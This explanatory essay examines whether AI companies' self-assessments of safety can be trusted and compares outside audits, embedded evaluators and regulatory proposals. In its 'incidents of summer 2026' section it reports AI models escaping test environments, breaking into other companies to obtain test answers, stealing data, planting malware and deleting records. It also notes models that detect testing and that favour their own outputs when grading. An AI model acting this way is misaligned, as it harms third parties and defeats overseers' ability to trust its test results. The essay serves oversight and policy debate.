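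Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But the situation he describes falls between bias and dishonesty, because people who want to be accurate know that one of the two possible answers would be commercially disastrous.

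The homework comparison also hides a trade-off. Letting a bad grade stop a product protects people, but it gives a company grading itself a strong reason to avoid awarding one. By dropping the pause, Anthropic made it easier to assess itself honestly but gave up much of the assessment's value. Someone with no stake in the product could give grades that still had consequences without feeling the same pressure. This seems a better argument for outside judges than any claim that the companies are lying.

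### An outside report card

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades the companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, its staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire, which five companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about against absolute standards, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

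| Company | Overall | Score (max. 4.3) | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
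| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

No company scored above a D+ for "existential safety", which means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause unilaterally.

The letter grades are less precise than they look. The institute appears to round down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, and a difference of 0.02 points accounts for OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since the previous edition. The indicators also reflect the institute's own views. A company can earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

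A bigger limitation is that the graders, though independent experts, had to rely heavily on what the companies chose to reveal. The institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. PBS later reported that hundreds of agents were involved and that some had tried to delete records of what they had done. One had written that its actions were "arguably unauthorized". Marcus complains that nobody at OpenAI acted on such warnings. The company missed this warning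 even though it was in writing, whereas the CIA's critics had voiced their doubts by phone and kept them out of the cables.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It discovered three break-ins by its own models at other companies, all of them some months old. A contractor had given a test environment internet access by mistake. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another. According to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody had noticed at the time. If the break-ins happened before June, Anthropic answered the questionnaire without knowing about them, and the expert panel gave it the best grade in the industry without knowing either. The panel's independence would not have helped, because nobody had looked for the break-ins.

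Anthropic disclosed those break-ins months after they happened. A delay like this can mean that a company was slow to notice a breach or slow to admit it. Anthropic's account points to slow detection, but outsiders can't easily check that account.

OpenAI and Anthropic published these failures themselves, which is a good answer to part of the charge, and Freedman and Hadfield give them credit for it. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive, because Hugging Face had already noticed the suspicious activity on its systems, whereas Anthropic could probably have kept its three break-ins secret.

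Companies also publish unfavourable test results in their system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Some companies have reported signs that a model could detect when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the tests less reassuring. The admission about GPT-5.3-Codex also came from OpenAI's own report, on page 29, and the company's critics would have had a weaker case without it.

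The companies don't always choose the quickest release, either. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the Future of Life Institute counts it among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Companies also know their systems best, and Freedman and Hadfield concede that most of the expertise is inside them. Gallagher accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting them lead while the technology moved faster than lawmakers.

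This record partly supports the claim that insiders miss serious errors, although in Anthropic's case the same insiders later found the error, after a competitor's bad news prompted them to look. It does little to resolve the complaint about trust, because outsiders can count only the failures that a company published.

A second, independent list of incidents would help to estimate how many go unpublished. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a company had published 20 incidents and outsiders had independently found ten, five of which were among the 20. That would suggest the company publishes about half of its incidents and the true total is near $20 \times 10 / 5 = 40$. The estimate would probably be low, since conspicuous incidents are likely to end up on both lists. But Freedman and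 Hadfield say that no independent institution would have discovered the July incidents, let alone compiled such a list, so for now the number of published incidents is only a minimum for the true total. OpenAI may have published every incident it knows about, but it has no way to prove that.

Developers often use AI models to grade answers, and researchers have found that a model used this way tends to rate its own output above work that people consider equally good. This extends the maxim beyond the institutions Zenko wrote about. Organisational bias cannot explain the preference, because a model has no career to protect or boss to please. The closest match in Zenko's account is cognitive bias. A company that uses a model to check the model's own output could therefore remove every commercial motive from the process and still get a grade that is too high.

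## Would outside auditors judge AI companies better?

The following example is invented. You think there is a 70 percent chance that a new AI system is safe. Its maker then tests it and announces that it passed. A safe system would pass this test 99 percent of the time, but an unsafe one would pass 80 percent of the time, because the maker overlooks the same faults when it designs the test as when it builds the system. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability that the system is safe is now

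$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.99}{0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.693}{0.933} \approx 74\%.$$

The announcement should barely change your mind. If an independent group runs a test that unsafe systems pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass is worth much more:

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.99}{0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.693}{0.753} \approx 92\%.$$

Suppose the auditor wants more work from the company, and so with probability $d$ it passes unsafe systems as often as the company would. Unsafe systems then pass with probability $0.2 + 0.6d$. If $d = 0.5$, a pass raises your confidence only to 82 percent. If $d = 1$, it raises your confidence to 74 percent, the same as the company's own assessment would, even though a separate organisation signed the report. An honest auditor with too little access or skill could also pass 80 percent of unsafe systems. So an auditor must be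 both able to find faults and willing to report them.

If the system fails its maker's own test, however, your confidence that it is safe should drop from 70 percent to about 10 percent, since a safe system hardly ever fails. That is a reason to give more weight to what OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026 than to what they say in their own favour.

### What an audit would examine

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which outsiders use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and practices. Brundage's institute, AVERI, led the work, with co-authors from more than twenty other organisations. Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI systems and could expect to do some of the auditing.

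The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might clear the public chatbot while staff use an internal version with broader permissions, or the company might loosen a filter a week later, making the report out of date. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the danger.

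The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), according to how much confidence they justify. The costs are the authors' own loose estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company conceals |
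| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training logs, records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety-related internal messages; authority to look anywhere | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception sophisticated enough to defeat the monitoring |
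| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspection and surprise visits by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Tricks that nobody has thought of |

The paper described AAL-1 as immediately feasible and predicted that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026. It said AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Until then, it recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

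The lower levels only partly answer the complaint about commercial interest. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests and could notice if the company had published only the flattering results, but still assumes the company isn't deceiving them. Anyone who thinks a company might lie needs at least AAL-3, which doesn't exist yet.

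Deeper access also creates a security risk, since each additional person who can reach a model gives thieves another way to get to it. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies. They suggest that auditors work on company premises and on monitored devices, and that only part of the team see the most sensitive material. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects each side's secrets from the other during a test, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

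The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes a more modest role for outsiders. They can check the company's own tests, apply different methods, or lend expertise the company lacks. They complement the internal process rather than replace it, and the developer decides when to bring them in and how deeply they investigate. This role is close to that of Zenko's red team. Rerunning a test can expose a scoring error, or a result that changes when someone rewords the question slightly. But a specialist the company hires to fill a gap in its team gives the public little new reason to trust the result.

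In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) look to auditors inside the company. Most listed companies already have internal auditors, who report to the board and are supposed to see everything. They can work all year round, with less risk of leaks than external auditors. Their reports could also reach the board without going through the managers they criticise, which might have helped the FAA's red team. Brundage and colleagues reply that internal auditors are not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on their own. A company could sensibly use internal auditors to catch its mistakes and external ones to assure outsiders.

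### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing has long had the problem of dependent auditors. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved Enron's accounts. In late 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits for years, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Congress then barred accounting firms from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

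Enron is a famous failure, so it has the same weakness as Zenko's cases. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence. Factories there had to hire an accredited auditor to measure their pollution, and each chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe working with the state regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors to this group at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

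Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates from boiler chimneys. When the technicians repeated the measurements, they found that 59 percent did. At least 88 percent of the offending plants (52 of every 59) had therefore received a clean report, which is worse than the 80 percent in the invented example. The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come only from finding more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

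The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. But it shows that accredited outside auditors can be nearly useless when the company they inspect hires them, and that the same auditors can do much better under different rules.

Marcus also wanted AI companies to pay for inspections. This fits the lesson from Gujarat if they pay into a common fund and someone else picks the inspector. Brundage and colleagues say that a fee should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still hope to be rehired. For AAL-3, they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees as a threat to their independence. AI auditors may struggle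 to stay under such a limit because there are so few frontier companies. Experts are also scarce, and many own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclosed them.

The harder problem is measurement. A technician can put a probe in a chimney and get the right answer, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI model might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". A good score on an alignment benchmark, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Paying auditors for accuracy won't help if two competent auditors can't agree on the right answer.

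This objection applies much less to questions of fact about a company. An auditor could check whether the company ran the tests it described, on the model it released, and whether it followed its own rules. The disputes over xAI's honesty limit and OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards were largely about such questions.

### How outsiders evaluate AI companies now

Until recently, third-party evaluators mostly tested models from outside the company, before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for giving evaluators access to a company's internal systems, documents and staff, usually in its offices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. At OpenAI's invitation, METR later investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

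In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also published priorities and principles for assessors, including that it should have time to fix problems before they publish. This delay is reasonable, since publishing a weakness immediately can help attackers. But a company that sets its assessors' priorities has some control over what they test.

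On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, with access to internal test transcripts and the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

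Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors may speak freely only to approved employees and can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

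On the AAL scale, these pilots seem to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Their best feature is that Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo can say when OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can draw their own conclusions from the refusals. The ban on publishing results about internal models is much harder to accept after a summer in which the most serious incident happened during internal testing.

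Access is useful only if it leads to evidence that others can assess. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* draws this distinction in its title. An assessor might see a worrying transcript and agree to remove it from the report. Readers would then have to accept the conclusion on the assessor's word instead of the company's, so they would need to know who the assessor is and what it depends on.

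Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing power, equipment and a place to work. That removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI can still decide whether to invite it back. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that the company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or merely permits one. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If he is right, it may not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, which says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

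*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. Any bias from these ties would push evaluators towards alarm, while the company has an interest in reassurance. Team B showed that outsiders with a shared outlook can make an estimate worse. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to bring in several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements, which seems better than looking for people with no opinions about AI.

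Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company had faulted the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said its investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers fear that the company's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because employees who don't know what is allowed may tell the next evaluator less.

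The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined what happens after evaluators publish serious problems. It collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, with 1,120 separate findings, and judged that 179 of these met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 adverse findings, but only one led to binding action.

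The 86 percent is probably too high an estimate of how often companies do nothing, because a company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a fix and credited the finding. Some companies surely fix problems quietly, but then outsiders can't tell whether the problem still exists. The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant, whereas most AI evaluators can only publish their findings.

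### Rival remedies in December 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He would base the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that American brokerage firms fund and a government agency supervises. It could hire scarce experts and pay them from a common fund. The danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the people meant to police it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Government supervision is therefore essential to this model, because without it the companies would be assessing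 each other.

Freedman and Hadfield prefer government-licensed private auditors who compete with each other. Competition might attract more people to the field and produce better methods. It could also reward the most lenient auditors if companies are free to choose. A licence may not prevent this, since Gujarat's auditors also had official accreditation. A licensing scheme would need somebody other than the companies to assign the auditors, or at least to recheck their work and withdraw licences.

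Government evaluators don't need to please a client, and a law could give them access without the companies' permission. But they would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the companies, usually for less money, and they answer to politicians who may want a particular result. The American and British governments already run institutes that test AI models with the companies' cooperation.

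The AI policy publication Transformer compares three proposals before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, which would give an evaluator's findings some force. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take eighteen months to start.
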